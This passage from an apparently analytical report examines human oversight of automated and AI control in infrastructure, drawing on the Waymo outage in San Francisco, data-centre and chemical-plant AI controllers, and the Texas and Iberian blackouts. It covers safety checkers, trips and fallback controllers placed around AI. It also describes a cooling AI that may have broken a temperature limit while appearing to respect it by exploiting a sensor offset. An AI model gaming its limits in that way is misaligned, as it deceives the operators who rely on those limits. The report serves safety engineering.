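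The ordinary average hides this risk because it is calculated as if requests were independent. One robot's camera can get dirty without the others being affected, but a storm, a power cut or a faulty software update affects them all. A company should therefore staff for the worst shared disturbance it expects to operate through, and decide what the machines will do if demand exceeds that level.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

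San Francisco's robotaxis faced such a disturbance when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's staff are therefore mostly on the loop, but they are in the loop when a car is waiting for their confirmation.

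The cars coped at first. According to Waymo's initial account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests for checks created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but the company had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

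Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed at about noon and that requests began to rise well above the usual volume at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the figures do not show how many cars were waiting for an agent.

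The city's account shows that a stop can do harm even if it ends by itself. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed for the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. One city bus or tram was stuck for 41 minutes.

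Human help was also hard to reach from outside. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said that the surge in requests that had slowed the cars had also delayed answers on the hotline.

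The two accounts differ on some points. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents and believes there were others it did not record. The city's reports also peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, a step that stops new trips but does not clear cars already standing in the road.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" and that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right. The cars stopped and asked for help when unsure, as their designers intended. This is a sensible default for one car, but hundreds of cars stopped at once become a hazard. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Handling each car separately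 would then increase the time per request just as the number of requests was rising.

Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If each request took 30 seconds, as in the robot example, all 70 would be fully occupied once every car asked for help every 21 minutes. That is ample for ordinary days, but hiring enough people for a city-wide power cut would be expensive, and hurrying the agents is risky. Senator Markey's office reports that every company in a Senate inquiry claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on this.

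Acting earlier would have been cheaper than employing more agents. Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge, and could have withdrawn cars based on the size of the power cut while agents were still answering promptly. It did begin returning cars to its depots at about 3 pm, but it did so because its own buildings had lost power. Waymo also had a warning on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

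Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, which helps it notice outages sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often and make some decisions that agents would otherwise make. Giving the cars these decisions is reasonable if they judge dark junctions well, but Waymo's accounts give the number of crossings without the share that were unsafe.

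Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies operating autonomous cars must be able to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and must direct their cars to leave a restricted area within two minutes of an official order (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). A company can direct its whole fleet at once, but the streets will clear only if the cars can leave without each waiting for a person.

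## Setting goals and limits from above the loop

People working above the loop set rules that apply to many cases at once. For example, when Waymo marks a region as blacked out, that setting changes how every car there treats a junction where the traffic lights are out. A mistake in one rule can recur hundreds of times before anyone notices.

The invented utility uses this mode to fill its water tanks when electricity is cheap. The AI starts and stops pumps around the clock, and engineers review its instructions once a week. The instructions have to settle five matters:

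| Decision | The utility's rule for its tanks |
|---|---|
| What the AI optimises | The lowest electricity cost over the next 24 hours |
| The operating envelope | Each tank between 50% and 95% full, with enough pressure in every street |
| Who comes first in a shortage | Hospitals and fire hydrants, then homes, then factories and parks |
| When the AI must hand over | A tank falls below 40%, a pressure sensor stops reporting, or no plan satisfies all the limits |
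| Who may suspend the AI | Any operator on shift, without asking; only the duty engineer may switch it back on |

The AI ignores anything that the goal and the limits leave out. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that Google, its AI company DeepMind and the equipment supplier Trane tested on the cooling systems of a university and a large mixed-use building. The AI's goal was to use as little energy as possible. It took the occupants' comfort and the wear on the machines into account only because people had written limits for them.

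An AI that minimises cost also tends to operate at the edge of its limits, because doing so often saves the most money. Operators who fill the tanks by hand might let one fall to 50% a few times a year, whereas the AI may do it every evening. Engineers should therefore choose a minimum they would accept as a normal level.

The handover threshold depends on how much time the operator needs. Suppose a tank holds 10,000 cubic metres and the city draws 400 an hour. If every pump had stopped, a handover at 40% full would give the operator ten hours before the tank ran dry, while a handover at 10% would give two and a half hours.

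A ranking of customers must be similarly precise. Software cannot put hospitals first unless someone has listed the valves that feed each hospital and keeps the list up to date.

### Writing a limit that a machine can enforce

An experienced operator understands "keep the pressure up", but software needs a sensor, a number, a period and a response. The utility might write:

*The lowest five-minute average at sensor P7 over the next hour must be at least 2 bar. If the average falls below 2 bar, or P7 sends no data for ten minutes, the ordinary pump controller takes over and calls an operator.*

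The averaging period matters as much as the number. A daily average of 3 bar would allow an hour with no pressure, as long as the other 23 hours averaged about 3.13 bar.

Limits on the AI's own commands are the easiest to enforce, because the software can discard any command outside the permitted range. A limit on the result, such as the pressure at P7, requires a prediction. The cooling AI that Luo and colleagues describe evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings within the command limits every five minutes. Ten neural networks predicted the effects of each combination. The software used disagreement among the networks as a measure of uncertainty and rejected any combination that might break a limit given that uncertainty.

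For the pumps, the same test would be:

Lowest predicted pressure − uncertainty ≥ 2 bar

Suppose the cheapest plan is to leave the pumps off until 11 pm. The predicted low is 2.2 bar, and subtracting the uncertainty of 0.3 leaves 1.9, so the software rejects the plan. Running one pump now costs more, but the predicted low is 2.4 bar with an uncertainty of 0.2. That leaves 2.2, so this plan passes. The test works only if the predictions and their uncertainties are about right, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not guarantee limits on results.

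Even a limit that the AI always obeys can fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose P7 is at the bottom of a hill and the highest homes are 15 metres above it. Water loses about 1 bar for every 10 metres it rises, so 2 bar at P7 leaves about 0.5 bar at the top. The AI can satisfy the limit all night while the taps in those homes barely run. If they need 1.5 bar, the utility has to raise the limit at P7 to 3 bar or, better, put a sensor in the highest street.

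Luo and colleagues report a real case in which the cooling water, as measured by the main sensor, could be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C). A sensor inside one of the chillers, the machines that cool the water, read 2°F higher than the main one. The AI learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

They present this as a useful discovery, and it is one if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was at 47°F and the AI was breaking the limit while appearing to stay within it. Someone had to check both sensors against a third instrument, because the limit alone couldn't be used to tell which was wrong.

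Limits can also conflict. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the results. The building managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every unacceptable one as a formula. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action. Other limits were so tight that the ordinary controller regularly did things the AI was not allowed to do.

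The engineers found the overly tight limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. A utility can make a similar comparison before it switches the AI on, by checking its proposed limits against a year of manual operation. If good operators broke a limit every week without causing harm, it is worth finding out whether the limit is too tight or the operators were lucky.

The data need checking too. Some sensors in the cooling project used different units from the limits. A maximum of 45, meant as Fahrenheit, would never take effect if the sensor reported in Celsius, because chilled water is far below 45°C.

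### Google's data centres

Google began using AI for cooling in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff learned better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the same savings without implementing them by hand.

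By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, choosing new settings every five minutes. Staff no longer approved each change, but they defined the safety limits and still supervised the system, so the arrangement combined the above-the-loop and on-the-loop modes.

The AI discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' list of limits. It ran on remote computers, so each data centre's control system checked the instructions again, against its own limits, before carrying them out. The second check protects against faulty instructions from outside, but not against a danger that both lists omit. Google also gave up some energy savings by confining the AI to a narrower operating range. Operators could end AI control at any time, which returned the cooling to the site's ordinary rules.

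Google reported that savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The company measured these savings against performance before AI control, so other changes at the data centres could account for part of the improvement.

The later tests with Trane are better evidence, though they also come from the companies involved and took place in other buildings. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and a well-tuned conventional controller. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and found savings of 9% and 13%. The AI saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was running near its maximum and there were fewer choices to make.

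Those tests also had stricter exit rules. The AI was automatically removed from control if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find a permitted action. Engineers could also switch it off if its choices made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, a person at Trane had to switch it back on. It makes sense for restarting the AI to be harder than stopping it, because stopping it by mistake wastes a little energy, while restarting it too soon can repeat the original fault.

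It is unclear how widely Google uses the system today. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the company deployed AI cooling across its global fleet, but gives little detail. Google states that its data centres used 9% more energy in 2025 than the computers in them, but that figure depends on everything from the buildings to the power supplies. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 claim to have cut cooling energy by up to 40%, and warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

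### A distillation column in Japan

The second deployment is closer to critical infrastructure, because a mistake could have spoiled a product or endangered a chemical plant. The chemical company JSR used a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level and use as much waste heat as possible. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could upset the balance, and conventional automation had failed to correct for these disturbances.

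Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, trained an AI on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked the AI's behaviour against past and live data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that for the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's proposed settings and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI began controlling the valves directly only after this review period.

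The AI had to keep the liquid within 5% of the target level and follow fixed rules. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, remained in force, and staff had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned (Yokogawa, 2022). They could stop it and return to the ordinary control system.

The AI ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa and its customer report that nobody had to take over and that every batch met the required standard. Yokogawa (2023) announced the AI's formal adoption after almost a year of testing, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. By the company's own figures, maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. This figure does not cover the whole plant's steam consumption.

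Interviews in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, unlike the results, show that operators phoned a member of the production team several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The AI was apparently working well, so stopping it would have gained nothing. But in a real emergency, an operator who felt the need to ask permission could lose valuable minutes, so the authority to suspend an AI has to be clear to whoever is on shift.

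Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how well the AI worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same AI model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later interview article describes a new, more stable version that started work after the shutdown in April 2022. It would be unwise to conclude from this case that a model or its limits can be kept without review after a plant modification.

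The AI is still in use. In 2026, Yokogawa-sponsored coverage in Control Global reported that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) describes a larger deployment at a Saudi gas plant, where several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acidic gases. According to company figures in Industry EMEA's *Aramco and Yokogawa Commission Autonomous AI Control Agents*, that plant now uses 5% less power and 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases.

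Four years of routine operation is evidence that AI can work within limits set by people. It does not show how often such attempts succeed, because companies rarely publicise the ones they abandon. Yokkaichi's staff now describe the AI's reliability as "100%", and people that confident may find it hard to keep looking for faults in its limits.

### Texas, 15 February 2021

The Texas blackouts show people setting priorities in a crisis, which neither deployment does, although the blackouts involved ordinary automation, not AI. Staff at ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, ordered local power companies to cut a total number of megawatts. The companies then chose which circuits to disconnect, using plans they had written beforehand. As a backup, relays were set to disconnect customers automatically if the grid's frequency fell from its normal 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz.

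In February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power stations in Texas and the gas supply that fed them. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), shows that ERCOT, the grid operator, followed escalation rules with measurable triggers. When its reserves fell below 2,300 megawatts, it called on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand. Reserves fell below 1,430 megawatts, the trigger for the last stage, at 1:18 am, and ERCOT ordered the first compulsory cuts two minutes later.

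| Time (am) | Frequency (Hz) | What happened | Total cuts ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 | ERCOT orders the first cuts | 1,000 |
| 1:26 | 60.001 | Frequency recovers, then starts to fall again | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | ERCOT orders 1,000 MW more | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | 59.496 | ERCOT orders 3,000 MW more | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | Below 59.4 | A nine-minute countdown starts at many power stations | 5,000 |
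| 1:54 | 59.304 | Frequency reaches its lowest point | 5,000 |
| 1:55 | 59.306 | ERCOT orders 3,500 MW more; frequency passes 59.4 within the minute | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | Rising | ERCOT orders 2,000 MW more | 10,500 |
| 2:02 | Above 60 | Frequency is back to normal | 10,500 |

The greatest danger was that the frequency would stay below 59.4 Hz for nine minutes. Protective relays would then have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for four minutes and 23 seconds.

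The inquiry concluded that the operators had carried out the emergency measures correctly, but keeping up with the lost output was hard. Between 1:35 and 1:49, power stations lost more than 3,200 megawatts of output, while ERCOT ordered only 1,000 megawatts of new cuts. It then ordered 8,500 megawatts of cuts in ten minutes. Larger cuts at 1:45 might have kept the frequency above 59.4 Hz, but the operators could not know how many more power stations would fail, and each order cut off homes in freezing weather.

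People could manage this emergency because the frequency took about 20 minutes to fall. If a large power station had failed at 1:54, the frequency could have dropped past 59.3 Hz before anyone gave an order. The relays would then have cut about 5% of demand, or roughly 3,000 megawatts. Some relays did trip slightly early and cut 276 megawatts. The inquiry could not tell whether the full automatic cut would have been enough, or whether such an abrupt cut would have knocked out more power stations.

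Later that day, the manual cuts began to weaken this automatic protection. By evening, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 megawatts of cuts. At least a quarter of the grid's load was supposed to be reserved for automatic cuts, and hospitals and other critical customers were also exempt. That left too few circuits to share the manual cuts, so power companies started using some of those reserved for the relays. The manual and automatic plans had each looked adequate, but they relied on the same circuits, and the relays could not use a circuit that was already off when the frequency fell again.

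The lists of critical customers failed in a similar way. Power companies had exempted listed customers from deliberate power cuts, but most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not listed. Cutting their power reduced the supply of gas to power stations, which worsened the electricity shortage. The inquiry could not determine by how much, because the storm was also cutting power to gas sites. An AI working from the same lists would have cut power to the same sites, but faster.

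More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected to the power cuts. The operators probably prevented something much worse that night, but they had only minutes to act and could not correct a list that others should have checked months before.

### How well people perform in this role

There is almost no direct evidence of how well people perform above the loop. Experiments on approval measure how many wrong proposals a reviewer catches. In an equivalent experiment, several teams would write limits for the same simulated plant, an AI would run it within those limits, and researchers would count the dangers each team missed. Researchers do not seem to have done this. Sharma and Pursiainen call for simulation-based training and exercises, which could provide such data, but they report none.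 For now, a utility has to infer what it can from cases like these.

Limits go out of date as the system around them changes. During the cooling tests, sensor readings drifted, then jumped when technicians recalibrated the sensors. Chillers lose capacity over months as dirt builds up, then recover when someone cleans them. Engineers also made several changes to the software that passed on the AI's commands. A weekly review may come too late for changes like these, so recalibrating a sensor or replacing a pump should trigger its own review. It also helps to record the reason for each limit, because an engineer who finds "at least 2 bar at P7" with no explanation cannot tell whether a new housing estate on the hill makes it wrong.

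A second weakness is that the people who set goals and limits can be far from the equipment. ERCOT did not foresee that its orders would cut power to gas sites, partly because other companies chose the circuits. The building managers in the cooling tests knew their plant well but had to express that knowledge in formulas for software written elsewhere. At Yokkaichi, experienced operators judged the AI's instructions before it operated any valves, which is probably the best protection in any of these cases. The utility could ask its pump operators to look for a night when the AI could obey every limit and still leave someone without water.

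A faulty limit also does more damage than a faulty approval. Approving one bad plan causes one bad action, but if the tank-filling AI chooses new settings every five minutes, a bad limit can affect 2,016 decisions before the next weekly review. The utility should therefore try a new limit on one tank first and have someone check the results the next morning.

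## Letting a function run without a person

The invented utility lets one of its six functions, releasing battery power when the grid's frequency falls, run out of the loop. With a time margin of minus 57 seconds, a person can't act in time, but that doesn't make the function safe without one. Sharma and Pursiainen accept unattended AI for this kind of work only if its design and safeguards assure safety, a condition that doesn't specify what the safeguards have to be. Some answers can be found in older automation, because engineers removed people from several dangerous functions long before they had AI.

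### Automation that already runs unattended

None of the systems in this table needs AI:

| Function | Why no person takes part | Rule | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | A short circuit does serious damage within a fraction of a second | Open the breaker if the current stays above a set value | A dead line |
| Automatic load shedding | A grid can collapse seconds after losing a large power station | Disconnect listed circuits if the frequency falls below a set value | A smaller load that the remaining power stations can supply |
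| Reactor trip | The chain reaction may have to stop within seconds, when operators are most likely to make mistakes | Insert the control rods if enough sensors pass a limit | A stopped chain reaction, with cooling |
| Driverless metro | The operator can run more trains, and add them at short notice | Brake if a train goes too fast or gets too close to the one ahead | A stationary train |

Four conditions make it acceptable to leave people out:

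- The specification is simple. An engineer can write the rule in a sentence or two and work out the right response to any reading.
- The equipment has a known safe state, so the device always has somewhere to go when something is wrong.
- The device works independently of the main controller. A relay still opens its breaker if the control room's computers have crashed.
- Technicians can test it regularly, because they know the right answer in advance. They inject a test current into a relay and check that it responds at the set value.

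Reactor trips show how much independence can improve reliability. Many reactors have four separate measuring channels and trip when any two show a dangerous reading. Suppose each channel fails to respond once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the trip fails only when at least three channels fail together, which happens about four times in a million. But if a technician has given all four channels the same wrong setting, they will all fail at once.

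Metros differ from the other three because a person can drive a train well. Operators could remove the driver because many staffed lines already relied for much of their safety on automatic protection, which brakes a train that is going too fast or gets too close to another. People in a control centre still watch the line and send staff to stranded trains, so only the driving is out of the loop.

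### How a learned controller measures up

The main guidance on AI and safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469. It covers AI used inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

A learned controller usually fails the first condition, because its behaviour comes from training data rather than a rule that somebody wrote. Gaps in those data can cause problems, and ISO/IEC warns that more training on common cases can also steer a model away from rare but critical ones. The battery's AI might learn from thousands of small dips in frequency and handle them well, yet respond badly to the sudden loss of a large power station.

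Testing is also much harder. A relay with one input and one threshold needs a handful of tests. If the battery's AI reads 20 measurements and each can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that tried a million every second would need about three million years, so engineers can test only a tiny sample. If the AI keeps learning after installation, the results of those tests describe an earlier version of the controller.

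The AI can't be independent of the main controller, because it is the main controller. The remaining condition, having a safe state, depends on the equipment, not on whether a person, a simple program or an AI runs it.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions, grades them by how much they reduce risk. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that the standard does not recommend AI at or above the second of its four levels, which starts at a hundredfold reduction in risk. The reasons include predictability, simplicity and freedom from design faults. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, so it is narrower than a general ban, but it fits the wider argument that if a learned controller can't meet the conditions itself, a simpler system around it must.

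### Putting a simple safety function around the AI

At the invented utility, the battery can release 50 megawatts. The arrangement below, with illustrative limits, follows the approach in TR 5469:

1. The AI reads the grid's frequency and proposes a setting, such as releasing 60 megawatts.
2. A checker, an ordinary program with fixed limits, compares the proposal with them. The battery may release at most 50 megawatts, may not charge while the frequency is below 49.8 Hz, and must keep 10% of its energy.
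3. If the proposal passes, the battery carries it out. If it fails, a simple backup rule sets the output at 10 megawatts for every 0.1 Hz below 50 Hz. At 49.7 Hz, that gives 30 megawatts.
4. A separate trip with its own thermometer disconnects the battery if its cells reach 60°C, whatever the AI or the checker has ordered.

The checker limits what the AI can command, and the trip limits what the equipment can do. Both are necessary because a permitted command can still be dangerous, for example if the cooling fans have failed. The AI must also be unable to change the trip. If one software update can change both the AI and the 60°C limit, a bad update can remove both layers of protection.

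In the second step, using the backup rule is safer than having the checker cut the 60 megawatts to 50, because an impossible proposal suggests that the AI has misread the situation. If the AI wrongly tried to charge the battery at 60 megawatts during a shortage, charging it at 50 would still do harm.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) lists three designs from TR 5469 for tolerating an AI's errors. The battery example includes two of them, a supervisor that confines the AI to safe actions and a backup that uses no AI. The third has several AI models vote or combines their outputs. This can catch an isolated mistake by one model, but the four-in-a-million figure for reactor channels does not apply, because models that learned from the same data tend to be wrong in the same situations.

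Flehmig and colleagues apply the guidance to ships that take on hydrogen fuel. Their AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts where the gas will spread, so operators can act early. If the gas becomes concentrated enough to burn, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps without input from the AI.

They place the AI at level D in TR 5469, the level for AI that has no effect on the safety function. Level C, for AI with an indirect effect, seems more accurate. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and this AI is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer. In their design, the AI and the shutdown system can also use the same sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

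How often a safety system has to act matters because no trip is perfect:

Accidents per year = dangerous situations per year × chance that the trip fails

Suppose a trip fails one time in 1,000. If the old controller needed it once every 20 years, an accident would happen about once in 20,000 years. An AI that saves money by running close to the limits might need the trip every year. Accidents would then be 20 times as frequent, about one in 1,000 years, even though the trip itself had not changed. A utility should therefore count how often the AI triggers its safety functions, and treat a rise as a warning even if every trip works.

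TR 5469 is guidance, but the standards bodies are preparing a specification, TS 22440, that will set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, includes in its scope non-AI safety functions around AI. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the draft volume of examples, closed in April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

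### What fixed limits miss

A series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the utility's battery stores 100 megawatt-hours, and the AI responds to seven small dips in one afternoon by releasing full power for 15 minutes each time. Each release is within the limits, but together they use 87.5 megawatt-hours, leaving only 2.5 above the 10% reserve. If a large power station fails that evening, the battery can supply full power for only three minutes before it reaches the reserve.

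The AI could also switch between charging and discharging every second or so. Each setting would be allowed, but the switching could make the whole grid oscillate. Engineers can add rules against both patterns, such as a larger reserve for big failures and a maximum number of reversals per minute. These rules catch only the sequences that somebody thought of, and each one makes the checker harder to test, until eventually it is no longer simple enough to do its job.

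Other equipment cannot be made safe just by stopping it. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, as designed. Their fuel kept producing heat, and when the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, all three melted down. A city's water supply has a milder version of this problem, because stopping the pumps protects them but leaves hospitals and fire crews without water.

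If stopping is dangerous, the fallback has to keep the equipment running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design with a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict a learned controller's authority without having to verify it completely.

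The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The simple controller needs time to recover, so the monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit:

Switching point = limit + rate of fall × (time to detect + time to recover)

Suppose water pressure must stay above 2 bar, and a bad decision by the AI could make it fall by 0.05 bar a second. If the monitor needs two seconds to detect the fall and the backup pumps need eight to stop it, pressure could drop by 0.5 bar in that time, so the monitor has to be set to switch to the backup pumps at 2.5 bar. If the AI normally runs the system at 2.4 bar to save electricity, the utility has to give up some of that saving or install faster pumps.

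### The record of driverless metros and unattended AI

Driverless metros have carried passengers for decades, in Lille since 1983. But comparing their accident rates with those of staffed lines can mislead, because driverless lines tend to be newer and many have platform doors that keep people off the track. Reliability is also hard to compare. A driverless line doesn't cancel trains because a driver is ill, but when a door jams, someone may have to travel to the train to fix it.

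Individual accidents show more clearly what a driver can and can't contribute. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver would probably have noticed at once. Ten years earlier, a train under automatic control in Washington hit a stationary train that the detection equipment had stopped detecting, and nine people died. The moving train had a driver in the cab, who braked too late to prevent the collision.

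Both trains used ordinary automation, and in both cases the protection relied on an incorrect signal. Metros are good evidence that a complicated service can run without drivers for decades on a closed track with a separate braking system. They provide little evidence about how a learned controller would perform without such protection.

AI has a much shorter record. The four years at Yokkaichi without problems caused by the AI are weak evidence about rare accidents. If failures occur at random, T years without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year. For four years, that is 0.75 a year, or one failure every 16 months. Ruling out a rate above one failure per 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, such as 300 identical plants running for ten years each.

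Such data do not seem to exist for AI that controls power grids or waterworks by itself. The results from Yokkaichi, the Saudi gas plant and Google's cooling systems are mostly about energy savings and come from the companies involved. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, notes that some modern local controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as load balancing, but gives no results for them. It advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice, and tells owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

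For now, the case for unattended AI therefore rests on the quality of the safety functions around it more than on its own record.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Safety functions can also do harm. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, automatic devices spread the collapse faster than anyone could respond. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. Investigators traced it to ordinary equipment, settings and rules, so it was not an AI failure. A Spanish government inquiry also ruled out a cyberattack, as Enlit reported.

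A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which presents the panel's final report, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and so raise it.

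Spain's operators had been adjusting the voltage by hand all morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected the voltage. Many involved shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators switched one reactor six times in three hours.

Shortly after noon, power swung back and forth across the grid for five minutes, then for another three starting at 12:19. Operators in Spain and France reduced Spain's exports and reconnected power lines. The swings died down, but these measures also left lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest by hand.

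Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E give the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many places; large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power as a result |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
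| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Only 22 seconds passed between the first trip and the loss of step. Overvoltage protection disconnected each plant to save its equipment. But the plants had been absorbing reactive power, so every disconnection raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

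A simplified calculation shows why such a chain can stop early or keep growing. Suppose each megawatt that disconnects raises the voltage enough to disconnect another k megawatts. If k is 0.5, an initial loss of 355 megawatts grows to 355 / (1 − 0.5), or 710 megawatts, and stops. If k is 0.9, it grows to 3,550 megawatts. If k is 1 or more, the chain continues until there is almost nothing left to disconnect. A plant owner can't find k by testing one relay, because k depends on everyone else's settings and on the state of the grid.

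Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, but the main problem was high voltage, which EPRI notes can get worse when demand is cut. According to the panel's simulations, more stored energy in spinning machines would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe's either.

Some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Correct settings could also conflict. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so a plant that followed the rules exactly might have had no margin.

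EPRI argues that operators could have done more before the last minute by bringing in more generators that actively control voltage. It adds that rapid manual switching can happen faster than software can check its effects, since the software typically runs every five to fifteen minutes. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, which used the panel's earlier factual report. Its criticism of the grid operator therefore deserves some caution, but its point about speed is hard to dispute.

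Connecting shunt reactors was a manual job and people were too slow to do it, so the blackout is a poor argument for putting people back in the loop. The panel recommends automating the job. It also wants generators to respond directly to voltage, owners and grid operators to check protection settings, and emergency plans to cover fast rises in voltage. ENTSO-E says the solutions are already technically feasible, and a simple controller can switch a shunt reactor without AI.

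The invented utility's battery could contribute to the same kind of collapse. Its 60°C trip is right for the battery, but on a very hot day, 40 batteries of the same make might all reach that temperature within a few minutes of each other and disconnect when the grid needs them. The utility can't discover this by testing its own trip, but the grid operator can by collecting the settings of every large battery and simulating them together. If too many would disconnect at once, owners can improve the cooling or have the batteries reduce their output gradually from 50°C, so that few reach 60°C.

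## Testing the arrangement and keeping operators able to take over

Engineers can simulate 40 batteries tripping without involving anybody on shift. But if safety depends on a person noticing a problem, refusing a proposal or taking over, they have to test the person and the AI together. A reliable AI and a skilled operator can still work poorly together, for example when the AI's rare mistakes look just like its good proposals.

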